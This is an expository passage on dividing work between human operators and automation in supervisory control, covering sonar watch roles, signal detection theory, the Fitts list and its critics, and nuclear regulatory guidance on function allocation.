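# Division of labour between human operators and automated sensing in supervisory control

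## What does a person do in a system that senses and acts by itself?

In supervisory control, machines sense and control a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and can intervene. Power stations, airliners, chemical plants, undersea robots and warships all run this way to some degree. The operator is the person who supervises the system while it runs. Function allocation means deciding which functions go to people, which to machines and which to both. Engineers have argued about it at least since 1951, when a committee under the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the Fitts list, eleven statements about which things people do better and which machines do better.

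The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a manager gives general directives and subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines the term in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, a computer closes a control loop: it reads its sensors, acts on the world, reads the result and acts again, while the operator sets the starting conditions and occasionally adjusts them. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data into a display or expand a command into detailed actions, even if it does not respond to feedback on its own. The operator may not be able to tell which is happening, because everything reaches them through the computer in both cases. The report's simplest example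 is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic doors.

In air defence, the operator's job has changed as automation has spread. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces this change from gun crews, who found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them, to operators of the Patriot missile system, who manage a pool of resources while software runs much of the engagement.

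### Five roles on a sonar watch

Sonar detects vessels by sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, while passive sonar only listens. The Canadian Navy's Halifax-class ships carried a hull-mounted sonar, the AN/SQS-510, used mainly in active mode, and towed a string of hydrophones (underwater microphones) for passive work. In *Function Analysis of AN/SQS-510 Hull Mounted Sonar*, Matthews and Webb (2001) used manuals and interviews with trainers and serving operators to break the work on the hull sonar into functions. Their account is about 25 years old, so it describes past rather than current practice, but it is unusually specific about who did what.

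Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who chaired the 1983 workshop, divides the operator's work into five roles that follow one another in time: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. (The workshop report has "instructing" for the second. "Teaching" is the wording in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, an online summary of Sheridan's 2021 account.)

Planning means deciding what the computer should do. On the ship, planning began with the mission, which could be to find a submarine, flush it out of an area, keep it from entering, or slip past in silence, in which case the ship sent no pulses. The crew next measured the water's properties, at least four times a day and as often as every fifteen minutes under threat. They then chose a value for the speed of sound and calculated how far the sonar would reach. Analysing weather, sea state and background noise took about half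 an hour, or hours in a complicated situation. Planning mistakes affect every later step, because the wrong settings can keep a real contact off the display.

The operator teaches the system by turning the plan into settings. They chose whether to listen or transmit, in which direction, at what frequency and power, and whether to switch on automatic detection. Setting the transmission took about a minute.

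Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. The hull-sonar operator looked for a sequence of three echoes before starting a track, the running record of a contact's position. An operator could realistically handle three or four contacts for sustained periods, or six for a short time. Passive sonar required more patience. Matthews, Bos and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effectiveness of Tools to Assist Sonar Operators*, describe a display with frequency along one axis and time along the other, on which a steady sound appears as a vertical line. One vessel produces between 25 and 100 lines. The operator steps window by window through the 20 to 100 directional beams that cover the ocean around the ship, which can take hours. Friendly ships nearby add hundreds or thousands of lines, so a second operator works through those and sets them aside.

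Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to take over by hand in an emergency. If a contact did not appear for three sweeps, the hull-sonar operator switched to a wide directional transmission and looked again before the supervisor declared it lost. Operators could also intervene by not using an automatic function at all. Osler, Pecknold and colleagues note that the AN/SQS-510, adopted by the navies of Canada, Portugal and Belgium, incorporated computer-aided detection and tracking. Yet the operators whom Matthews and Webb interviewed generally left automatic detection off because it produced too many false tracks, and somebody had to check each one.

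Learning means using experience to plan better, and the operators' opinion of the automatic detector is a fair example. The formal record was weaker because operators kept the log by hand on paper and sometimes stopped when they had to give events their full attention. The log was therefore probably least complete for the hours most worth studying.

Sheridan and Hennessy arrange these roles in nested loops. The operator makes adjustments within monitoring at very short intervals, returns from intervening to instructing over a longer interval, and applies what was learned to planning over the longest. On the sonar watch, these loops roughly correspond to adjusting the display during a sweep, reconfiguring the sonar after losing a contact, and deciding how to use the automatic detector on the next patrol.

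With automatic detection off, this sonar is supervisory control only in the broad sense, since the computer builds the picture and the person closes the control loop. Some sonars automate more. TWZ's *Veteran Submariner On How Sonar Crews Tirelessly Hunt Enemies They Can't Even See* describes a system that marks sounds matching preloaded threats and keeps each contact's history without operator action. The sonar supervisor makes a separate estimate of the target from the raw acoustic data to check the work of the team at the fire-control computers.

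### Four stages, and the sensor apart from the detector

The five roles describe a person's whole watch. For a single task, such as handling one echo, a finer division is useful. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, or "level".

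On the Halifax-class ships, the hardware acquired the information using settings the operator had chosen. People and machines shared the analysis. Software processed the sound and drew the display, and the operator picked out the echo, located its source and classified it. In the decision stage, the sonar control supervisor and the anti-submarine warfare commander resolved ambiguous tracks. The action stage consisted of reporting the track and, with permission from command, changing the transmission to keep hold of the contact.

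Considering the stages separately helps to locate a failure. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot, in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring, successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, but also fired on friendly forces because of misclassified tracks. In those cases, the fault was in the analysis stage, and the acting stage worked. Handovers between person and machine can also cause errors. On the hull sonar, an operator who switched displays could leave the symbol for a contact some distance from the actual echo, and the computer would then calculate a false bearing and an absurd speed, 90 knots in one example.

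A person and a machine can also usefully share a single stage. Matthews, Bos and colleagues tested an aid for the tedious job of accounting for friendly ships' noise. The computer laid the expected pattern of a known ship over the display, and the person judged whether it matched. They trained twenty volunteers on a simplified simulation. Each additional ship on a beam added 126 seconds of work without the aid and 17.6 seconds with it, and volunteers with the aid got through the full set of beams 4.6 times as often. However, the study mainly measured speed and workload rather than whether the matches were correct.

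People often call both a physical sensor and an automated detector "the sensor". A physical sensor turns sound, light or heat into readings. An automated detector is a sensor together with the rule or trained model that turns its readings into a verdict, such as "target" or "no target". The sensor and the rule or model may come from different makers. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *CANTASS*, an article on the Canadian towed-array sonar, credits the US Navy with the hydrophone array and Litton Systems Canada with the signal processor.

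No human ear could replace a towed array, but a person looking at the array's output may still be better at detection than the software that processes it. The developers of the Canadian system seem to have relied on this. In an interview published by CNTHA, the Canadian naval technical history association, a participant in the system's development calls the operator's part in detection and classification a key design advantage. What operators can do also depends on the sensor. The hull sonar's audio was too poor for even skilled operators to analyse a source by ear.

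The weak point of a modern detector can still be its decision rule, which turns sensor readings into a verdict. Passive sonar has moved from classical statistical tests towards models trained on data, but the output is usually still a single score or a yes or no, according to Part II of *From Signals to Evidence* (2026). Most ordinary audio models were designed with human hearing in mind, so they respond chiefly to loud patterns and miss the weak, regular signals that matter in sonar, a problem that better hydrophones would not fix. The confidence score attached to a verdict may also be poorly calibrated, according to Part I of *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), so contacts scored at 90% may not be real nine times in ten. A fair comparison between a person and an automated detector therefore gives both the same readings, because a good sensor can otherwise make a bad decision rule look better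 than it is.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory provides the measure of accuracy. Engineers developed it to rate receivers of noisy radio signals, and psychologists soon extended it to people trying to detect faint stimuli (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*).

Each sweep of the sonar can be treated as a trial. Either a submarine's echo is present or there is only noise, and the observer, human or machine, answers yes or no. When there is an echo, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. When there is only noise, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of trials with an echo that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials with only noise that get one. The rest are misses and correct rejections, respectively, so these two rates also determine the rates of the other two outcomes.

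Describing an observer's performance takes more than one number. An operator who reports a submarine on every sweep has a hit rate of 100% but is useless. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well an observer distinguishes signal from noise from how readily the observer says yes. Each sweep yields some amount of evidence, such as the brightness of a mark for a person or a score for a machine. With noise alone, the evidence varies around an average in a bell curve, and a signal shifts that curve upwards. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the observer starts to say "signal".

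To recover d′ from the two rates, put the middle of the noise curve at 0, the middle of the signal curve at d′ and the criterion at k. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Noise exceeds the criterion at a rate whose z is −k. Signals exceed it at a rate whose z is d′ − k. Subtract the first from the second and k drops out:

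d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose an operator catches 84% of echoes with a 16% false alarm rate. After a run of pointless alerts, the operator becomes more cautious, and the figures fall to 69% and 7%. Has the operator got worse at the job?

| Criterion k | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (eager) | 93% | 31% | 1.5 − (−0.5) | 2 |
| 1.0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% | 1.0 − (−1.0) | 2 |
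| 1.5 (cautious) | 69% | 7% | 0.5 − (−1.5) | 2 |

Sensitivity (d′) is about 2 both times, and only the criterion has moved. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every criterion gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, and all three rows of the table lie on the same curve. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. Greater sensitivity bows the curve towards the corner with all hits and no false alarms. An observer with a d′ of 3 would catch about 94% of echoes at the cautious operator's 7% false-alarm rate.

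Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock explain that researchers can draw the curve by collecting answers such as "yes, sure", "yes, not sure", "no, not sure" and "no, sure", without asking anyone to change criterion. Counting only the first answer as a yes gives a strict point on the curve, counting the first two gives a laxer one, and so on. This is even easier for a machine, because researchers can just move the threshold on its score.

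The formula assumes bell curves of equal width. If evidence from signals varies more than evidence from noise, the calculated d′ changes as the criterion moves, and the full curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate is a safer guide. A common summary of that curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal yields more evidence than a randomly chosen stretch of noise. The area is 0.5 for guessing and about 0.92 for a d′ of 2. A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z, so d′ can't be calculated directly from it, which is a problem in small experiments.

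The sonar operators' complaint that automatic detection gave too many false alarms does not by itself identify the cause. The detector may have had a low d′. It may instead have had a decent d′ but a threshold set too low, which raising it would fix, or submarines may have been rare.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock point out that the same measure also applies to a person and a machine working together, if we treat the two as one observer and score their final answer. Suppose the operator above, with a d′ of 2, gains an automated detector and the pair reaches 90% hits with 10% false alarms. The pair's d′ is about 2.6, so it is more sensitive than the operator alone. If the pair instead reaches 93% hits with 31% false alarms, it catches more submarines than the operator did alone, but the operator could have done as much by saying yes more often.

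All this requires an agreed definition of a signal, which can be hard to establish outside the laboratory. In the air traffic rule that Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock use, a conflict means two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may treat a pair 8 miles apart as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, and may be untroubled by a pair 6 miles apart in level cruise. Scoring strictly by the 5-mile rule would count sensible early action at 8 miles as a false alarm. In *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) examined controllers working with an automatic alerting system and found that the traditional theory only partly explained their decisions. Some controllers acted independently of the alert, and others waited for more information before responding to it.

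## Can a list of human and machine strengths decide who does what?

The Fitts list also began in air traffic control. In December 1949 Morris Viteles, who chaired the US National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology, discussed a possible study with Dean Brimhall of the Civil Aeronautics Administration and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. The Air Navigation Development Board, the government body planning the future air traffic system, funded the study. Ten psychologists from eight laboratories spent part of the summer of 1950 visiting control centres, manufacturers and agencies, then met for ten days in late August to plan and write. More than twenty-five other specialists criticised or added to the drafts. The result was *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), an 84-page proposal for a research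 programme in which the list takes up part of one page.

The psychologists needed some forecast of what people would do in the future system before they could recommend research on it. They sketched four possible arrangements. Fully automatic control would have no operators, leaving psychologists only production and maintenance to study. Under automatic control with human monitoring, a person would look for faults and take over in an emergency. Under semi-automatic control, machines would do most of the work while people handled certain critical functions that need reasoning, judgement and planning. In the fourth arrangement, people would keep primary control, much as they had it in 1951, but with far better computers, displays and communication links. Fitts and colleagues did not think all four equally feasible or desirable. They particularly distrusted the monitoring role and suggested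 that machines should monitor people instead.

### Eleven statements and their small print

To help choose among these roles, the group asked what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

| Better in 1951 | Ability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting small amounts of light or sound | The eye and ear respond to extremely weak signals, though machines can sense wavelengths that people cannot |
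| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and no instrument was as versatile |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A machine tries only the solutions its designer planned, while people try many |
| People | Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part when needed | People connect new memories with old ones, and machine memories were poor at selective recall |
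| People | Reasoning inductively | Nobody had built a machine that could form a new principle from a mass of data |
| People | Exercising judgement | An experienced controller can use similar emergencies, seen or only heard about, to handle a new one |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | A person needs over 0.1 seconds to react even in ideal conditions, and disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start a recovery on instruments |
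| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors, respond more uniformly and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | People find it hard to clear their short-term memory, and nobody can be sure they noticed a fact, so controllers ask pilots to confirm |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A machine can examine every deduction from a set of postulates, although people must supply the postulates |
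| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can attend properly to only one demanding problem at a time |

The number eleven is slightly arbitrary, because the summary at the front of the 1951 report lists speed and power separately and so has six abilities each for humans and machines.

Both halves of the list compare people with "present-day machines", and the 1951 report warns that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". It also admits that some of its statements about human capacity are little better than informed opinion. The list was a set of hypotheses in a request for research money, and the report calls the comparison a starting point. The first of its nine research objectives was to find out how well people and machines perform the critical tasks of air traffic control, including how much individuals differ and how much training they need.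 Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about models of automation decades later, also read the report as a call for a programme to collect performance data.

Besides asking who does a task better, the group proposed that the best-informed person should normally make a decision, close to where the information arises, and that designers should share the workload fairly. Their example was a pilot with too much to do during an instrument approach. A radar operator on the ground could relieve the pilot by tracking the aircraft and reading out headings and rates of descent, or an onboard computer could do so by indicating how far to bank and pitch.

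Workload can overturn an allocation based on strengths. Suppose an operator and an automated detector must cover two sonar channels with 100 real contacts in each, and the operator can watch only one channel. False-alarm rates are the same throughout. On the first channel, the operator would find 90 contacts and the detector 85. On the second, the operator would find 80 and the detector 50. The operator is better at both, so a comparison of strengths would assign the operator both channels, which is impossible. Putting the operator on the first channel and the detector on the second finds 90 + 50 = 140 contacts. Swapping them finds 85 + 80 = 165, because the operator's lead over the detector is 30 contacts on the second channel and only 5 on the first. Economists call this comparative advantage. The Fitts list can't identify it because the list shows only which of the two is better at a task,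 not by how much.

### Jordan: complementary, not comparable

By the early 1960s, people who had tried to allocate functions systematically were dissatisfied. Two practitioners, Swain and Wohl, concluded that no adequate method existed and that ten years of work had brought the field no closer to one than Fitts had in 1951. Nehemiah Jordan took up their complaint in 1963 and blamed the practice of comparing humans with machines.

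Jordan wrote that the facts in every existing version of the list were correct, but he objected to how people used them. A machine performs consistently but isn't flexible, while a person is flexible but can't be relied on to perform consistently. Jordan called the two complementary, meaning that each supplies what the other lacks. A designer who asks which is better at a function treats them as interchangeable and may never consider a design that uses both.

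The claim that people and machines can't be compared is too strong. An operator and a detector can be given the same recordings, and if one has a d′ of 2 and the other a d′ of 3, they have been compared, even though a brain and a circuit work differently. Jordan's own proposal also depends on comparison, since a designer can't know that the operator supplies what the detector lacks without testing both on the same cases. But Jordan was right that a comparison doesn't settle who should do the task. Two observers with the same d′ may miss different submarines, so a designer who gives the whole function to the observer with the higher d′ can lose detections that only the other would have made. The objection therefore counts against using the list literally to assign functions, but not against the statements in it.

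About sixty years after the list appeared, the human factors researchers Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended it against Jordan and later critics, complaining that theories built on partnership between people and machines do not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. That criticism is fair to make of general appeals to teamwork, but less fair when somebody has measured how a person and a machine perform a function together, because the result can settle whether to automate it.

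### If it can be specified, can it be automated?

Jordan thought that comparing people with machines would lead engineers to "design the man out of the system", a conclusion the psychologist James Reason restated in 1987. To make the comparison, an engineer must describe the function in terms that fit both. If the description is exact, engineers can use it as the specification for a machine, which will probably do the job faster and more consistently than a person. People therefore keep only the functions that nobody has managed to describe exactly.

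In 1962 Fitts, who had edited the list, argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a device that did the same. If no machine can match a person at something, that only reveals a gap in psychology. In the same work he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". By his reasoning about models, the six human entries record what psychologists and engineers did not yet know how to do in 1951, so the list cannot be a permanent account of human nature. Fitts and his co-authors had not offered it as one, and had included a warning about future machines.

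De Winter and Dodou answer that the paradox is false because the list reserves for people those abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody can describe in mechanical terms. This reply is weak because Fitts and colleagues wrote only that nobody had succeeded in building a machine with such abilities, and de Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since enabled computers to reason inductively.

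A better reply is that the argument confuses describing a result with describing how to achieve it. "Find the submarines in these recordings with no more than 7% false alarms" describes a result exactly enough to score an operator and a detector against each other, but doesn't describe how either should do it. An engineer can therefore compare a person and a machine on a function without knowing how to build a machine that performs it well. Engineers can also train a model on labelled recordings to do a job that nobody can describe step by step, so having a skill that is hard to put into words no longer protects an operator's job.

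The paradox does identify a real danger in how designers apply the list. If they automate everything a machine does better and give people the rest, nobody has asked whether what is left makes a sensible job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes this way while leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions may expand the problems with the operator instead of eliminating them. The 1951 group had proposed two rules that would have helped but are not on the list, namely that human tasks should provide activity and should be interesting in themselves.

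### Automation changes the job that remains

The most damaging objection to these lists is that they assume substitution, in which a machine replaces a person at one task and everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, raise this objection against all "men are better at, machines are better at" (MABA-MABA) lists. They argue that automation instead transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Because these effects are qualitative, a tally of who does what can't capture them. Dekker later added that exploiting a computer's strength does not replace a human weakness, but creates new human strengths and weaknesses that designers often fail to anticipate.

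The 1951 report contains a good example, although the equipment involved was not automatic. Most air-route control centres had installed new flight progress boards, and their layout prevented the assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. The assistant could no longer help with many parts of the work or learn the controller's job by watching. According to the report, the Civil Aeronautics Administration might soon have to set up special schools to train controllers. Nobody had assigned the function "train the assistant" to the old boards, so a comparison of functions would not have revealed that the new ones lacked it. Automatic detection likewise gave the sonar operators a new job, checking its false tracks.

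A list of human and machine strengths treats a person's ability at a task as fixed, but that ability depends partly on what the machine does. Accurate comparisons of separate tasks may therefore still lead to a poor design. Suppose a designer measures how well pilots fly by hand, decides that they are good enough to serve as a backup, and gives routine flying to the autopilot. After some years the pilots have had little practice, and the original measurement is no longer accurate. Fitts and colleagues themselves warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their manual skill.

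De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report anticipated much of this, including the loss of skill, the difficulty of taking over without a current picture of the traffic, and the shift towards planning and judgement as machines do more. They are right, but those warnings are in the chapter surrounding the list, and engineers who took only the list from the report missed them.

Gavan Lintern's more practical reply was that researchers who abandon function allocation can't expect engineers to take them seriously. Somebody has to decide whether software or a person shuts down a reactor, and answering the question that Dekker and Woods prefer, "How do we make them get along together?", does not settle that. Both sides can have most of what they want if designers compare whole arrangements. Designers could run the sonar watch with and without automatic detection, give crews enough time to get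 used to each arrangement, and then count hits, false alarms and hours of work. The test would still lead to an allocation, and its results would include any effect the automation had on the operators' habits.

More recently, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticised the motive behind the human engineering that Fitts helped to found. It argues that the field sought from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them, through training, design and automation. The 1951 text only partly supports this. Viteles's foreword endorses the principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines", and quotes a reviewer, Thomas Gordon, who warned against modelling people exclusively as machines. But the report also describes a person as "essentially a one-channel computer" and, in five of the eleven statements, faults people for lacking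 a machine's strengths.

### The list as a prediction

De Winter and Dodou defend the list mainly by treating it as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers automate, and they drop the idea that it should tell engineers what to do. According to the theory, engineers automate a function when a machine surpasses a person at it, and otherwise see no point in doing so. De Winter and Dodou judge the theory by six criteria borrowed from cognitive science: whether it has plausible assumptions, agrees with what is known, can be understood, is simple, describes the data, and extends to new cases.

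The list is clearly simple and easy to understand. As evidence that it is also descriptively accurate, de Winter and Dodou point to the usual arrangement in aviation, robotics and cars, where machines collect data and run the control loops while people diagnose, plan and decide. Engineers automate routine, repetitive tasks first. More elaborate models tend to apply more narrowly. One calculates a driver's mental workload from age, speed and the curve of the road to time the messages the car displays, but they doubt that it would hold up outside the laboratory.

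The theory works as a rough prediction, and it even fits the sonar operators' preference for finding contacts themselves. However, the evidence is a broad impression of several industries. Nobody has taken a sample of functions, recorded whether people or machines were better at each, and checked how often engineers chose accordingly. The theory is also flexible, because de Winter and Dodou count cost as part of performance, so a machine that does a job worse but more cheaply can count as surpassing the person.

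Advances in technology can make the eleven statements from 1951 false, and de Winter and Dodou concede that perhaps not all of them still hold. Their defence works best for the general rule that engineers automate what machines do better. That rule can remain true through any advance, because anyone applying it compares humans and machines afresh and updates the entries. However, correctly predicting what engineers will automate does not show that they chose well. Patriot's errors, for example, arose in the classification of tracks, which its designers had chosen to automate.

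Other critics object that the list omits factors such as job satisfaction, stress, maintenance, tasks that both or neither can do well, and the option of switching a task back and forth during operation. De Winter and Dodou answer that a scientific model should not try to include everything. That is reasonable for a theory, but one of the missing factors may decide a designer's choice. The 1951 report names several of the missing factors, including cost, training and the number of years a controller can stay in the job. It supposes that for any fixed budget, one combination of people and machines is probably the most efficient, and to find it a designer would need prices as well as a list of strengths.

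### What nuclear regulators ask for

Complaints about the lack of progress continued after Swain and Wohl. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, found that researchers had achieved little in balancing roles between people and computers in more than sixty years. Regulators still have to judge designers' allocations, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has formal guidance for doing so.

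Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review human factors engineering programs using *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). The NRC divides a review into twelve elements, one of which covers both analysing what functions a plant needs and allocating them. According to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the guidance lets designers assign a function to personnel, to automation or to a combination of the two, so its definition of allocation incorporates Jordan's point.

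*Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with two questions that date back to work for the regulator in 1983. The first is whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety reasons for instance, and the second is whether it is achievable. If the answer to either is no, designers must divide the tasks. Neither question is about whether people or machines are better. A machine must operate a valve that has to close faster than anyone can react, whatever else people are good at, and people must do any task that no machine can do. Relative strengths matter only for the remaining functions, which are the majority.

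In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), five of the regulator's staff, searched for methods for dividing work between people and machines published since 1983. They screened 8,729 titles and kept 123 sources. More than 39% of the sources used purely qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work without measuring anything. Nearly 25% used quantitative methods, often with a model or simulation, and the share using mixed methods fell between the two. The quantitative methods seemed to appear about five years later than the qualitative ones, but the trend was not statistically significant (r = 0.04, p = 0.61), so the review does not show that the field has moved steadily from judgement to measurement.

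To keep the work manageable, the reviewers set aside the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 items, and oddly, they give "function allocation" as an example. They then added 44 sources from the reference lists of the papers they had kept, which probably recovered the well-known work but may have missed papers that few people cite. They also excluded research on driving, so the percentages do not describe function allocation in general.

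Most of the sources still divide work according to strengths, though few cite the Fitts list by name. In 1951, detection and perception headed the list's human column. The literature that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed commonly assigns detection and identification to machines and keeps decisions for people, especially where the risk is high. The reviewers present this as continuity with Fitts, but only the method is the same, since two of the entries have changed. They also present it as a consensus among authors, which is weaker evidence than test results would be. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, looked beyond nuclear power, analysed 17 papers closely, and also described people as good at understanding context and machines as good at processing large amounts of data.

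The sources agree more on whether an allocation should stay fixed. Of the 123 sources, 111 discuss how to keep operators involved, and Dickerson and colleagues report that all of these favour dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine during operation. In one system for assembling devices, software first divides the tasks using estimates of how demanding each one is. It then tracks the human assembler's speed and errors, gives the robot more to do if the person falls behind, and restores the original division once the person recovers. Most papers recommend letting the operator control the switching. They also recommend moderate automation, where the machine acts after a person approves, or acts and leaves the person a set time to intervene. This unanimity calls for some caution, since people who study dynamic allocation are likely to expect it to work.

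Some methods also account for how automation changes a job. A 1993 framework by Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues, described in the review, lets a designer hand over a whole task, split it between person and machine, or transform it into a different task. The third choice is a partial answer to Dekker and Woods, because the designer has to state what the new task will be.

New reactors complicate the choice further, since physical processes can do some of the work. An inherent safety characteristic is a property of the reactor that removes a hazard, such as a nuclear reaction that slows as the core heats up. A passive safety feature is engineered equipment that relies on something like gravity and needs no power. Dickerson and colleagues use a burst tube in a steam generator to show how operators, automation and physical processes can share the work. The reactor would probably shut down automatically,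 with the operator as backup. The operator would then follow written procedures to isolate the damaged generator by closing valves and redirecting water, though a designer could give some of those steps to software. Meanwhile, natural circulation would cool the core without anyone controlling it. Dickerson and colleagues classify natural circulation as a passive feature in one place and an inherent characteristic in another, so the categories are evidently hard to apply.

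The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors, in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. According to NRC slides from 2026, 34 advanced designs were in pre-application discussions. Applicants who choose Part 53 must describe how they will assign safety functions to human action, automation, active features, passive features or inherent characteristics (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*). That provision doesn't prescribe a method for choosing among them.

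The same regulation does fix a few allocations in advance. Every plant must let licensed operators start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed, even if automation would do it better. Each plant must also have engineering expertise available to the shift in case the crew meets a situation that procedures and training do not cover. In this second requirement, the regulator relies on people for improvisation and judgement, as Fitts's group did.

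Dickerson and colleagues want future allocations to rest on more data, and suggest simplified control-room simulators as a cheap source. One of these, Rancor, can represent different levels of automatic control. Large numbers of volunteers with no experience of reactors can use such simulators, which makes it practical to test many divisions of work. So that novices can take part, researchers restrict the tasks to practised actions and following rules, which novices and operators do in much the same way. These experiments therefore leave out the unforeseen problems for which designers most often keep a person in the control room.

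## Do people still detect signals in noise better than machines?

Detection is the first human entry on the Fitts list, but the methods that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed commonly assign it to machines. Whether this is right depends on the kind of detection.

"Detection" covers at least three abilities. The first is responding at all to very faint light or sound. People do this extremely well, but instruments now do too. The second is deciding whether a known signal, such as a particular tone or shape, is present in noise. A well-designed machine beats a person at this, though a mediocre one may not. The third is recognising an object or a word that blur, clutter or other voices have partly hidden. People were far ahead at this until about 2020, and since then the best models have matched or passed them in most of the tests below.

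### The match, the wire and the ear

Fitts and colleagues supported their first entry with three examples. A person could see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, or a black wire 1/16 inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile away. The human ear "can almost detect the random collisions of molecules of air".

People probably cannot see a candle flame ten miles away with the naked eye. In *At What Distance Can the Human Eye Detect a Candle Flame?*, Krisciunas and Carona (2015) used a small astronomical camera to compare a candle 338 metres away with Vega, one of the brightest stars. After correcting for the eye's sensitivity to different colours in the dark, they calculated that a candle 2.6 km (1.6 miles) away looks as bright as a sixth-magnitude star, which is about the faintest that people can usually see under a dark sky. At ten miles, it would be as faint as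 a tenth-magnitude star, and even an experienced observer would need binoculars on a tripod to see it.

This is not a direct test, because a match is briefly brighter than a candle when it flares. But brightness falls with the square of distance, so to be just visible at 15 miles, the flare would have to be about (15 ÷ 1.6)² ≈ 88 times as bright as the candle, or about 14 times for the rare observers who can see eighth-magnitude stars. Neither figure accounts for any light absorbed by the air.

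The candle also illustrates the 1951 report's concession that machines can respond to wavelengths people cannot see. The candle and Vega looked about equally bright to the experimenters, but the camera recorded a signal from the candle 9.3 times as strong as Vega's, because a candle emits much of its light at the red end of the spectrum and beyond, where the eye is a poor detector.

The claim about the wire is easier to believe. At a quarter of a mile, the wire spans about 0.8 seconds of arc, while the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the eye are roughly 30 seconds of arc apart, so nobody could make out its shape. But the eye's optics blur the wire's shadow into a line of perhaps 1% dimming, and a long line is easier to detect because many cells dim together. Seeing the wire therefore depends on sensitivity to contrast rather than fine resolution, and a camera with a long lens could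 easily detect it.

The 1951 description of the ear by Fitts and colleagues is still largely accurate. At the threshold of hearing, the eardrum moves by around one picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom, according to *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* (2025). Fitts and colleagues also wrote that the ear was far more efficient at low energies than "any existing microphone", but that comparison covers only the microphones of 1951.

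### Can a person see one photon?

Light comes in photons, so nothing can detect less than one. Experiments in the 1940s led researchers to conclude that a person in the dark can see a flash of fewer than about ten photons arriving within some 300 milliseconds. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2013) recounts this work and rates the eye as comparable with the best man-made light detectors. However, *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (2017) notes that estimates of the minimum range from a few photon responses in the retina to several tens, because behavioural data do not tightly constrain the models that produce the estimates.

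Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, sent single photons towards observers' eyes. They used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. When a camera detected one of the pair, the experimenters knew that the other had gone towards the observer's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for 35 to 40 minutes before each session. On every trial they heard two tones, only one of which could come with a photon. They chose a tone, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing, and rated how sure they were.

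Over 2,420 single-photon trials, observers were right 51.6% of the time (p = 0.0545). When they felt surest, they were right 60% of the time (p = 0.001).

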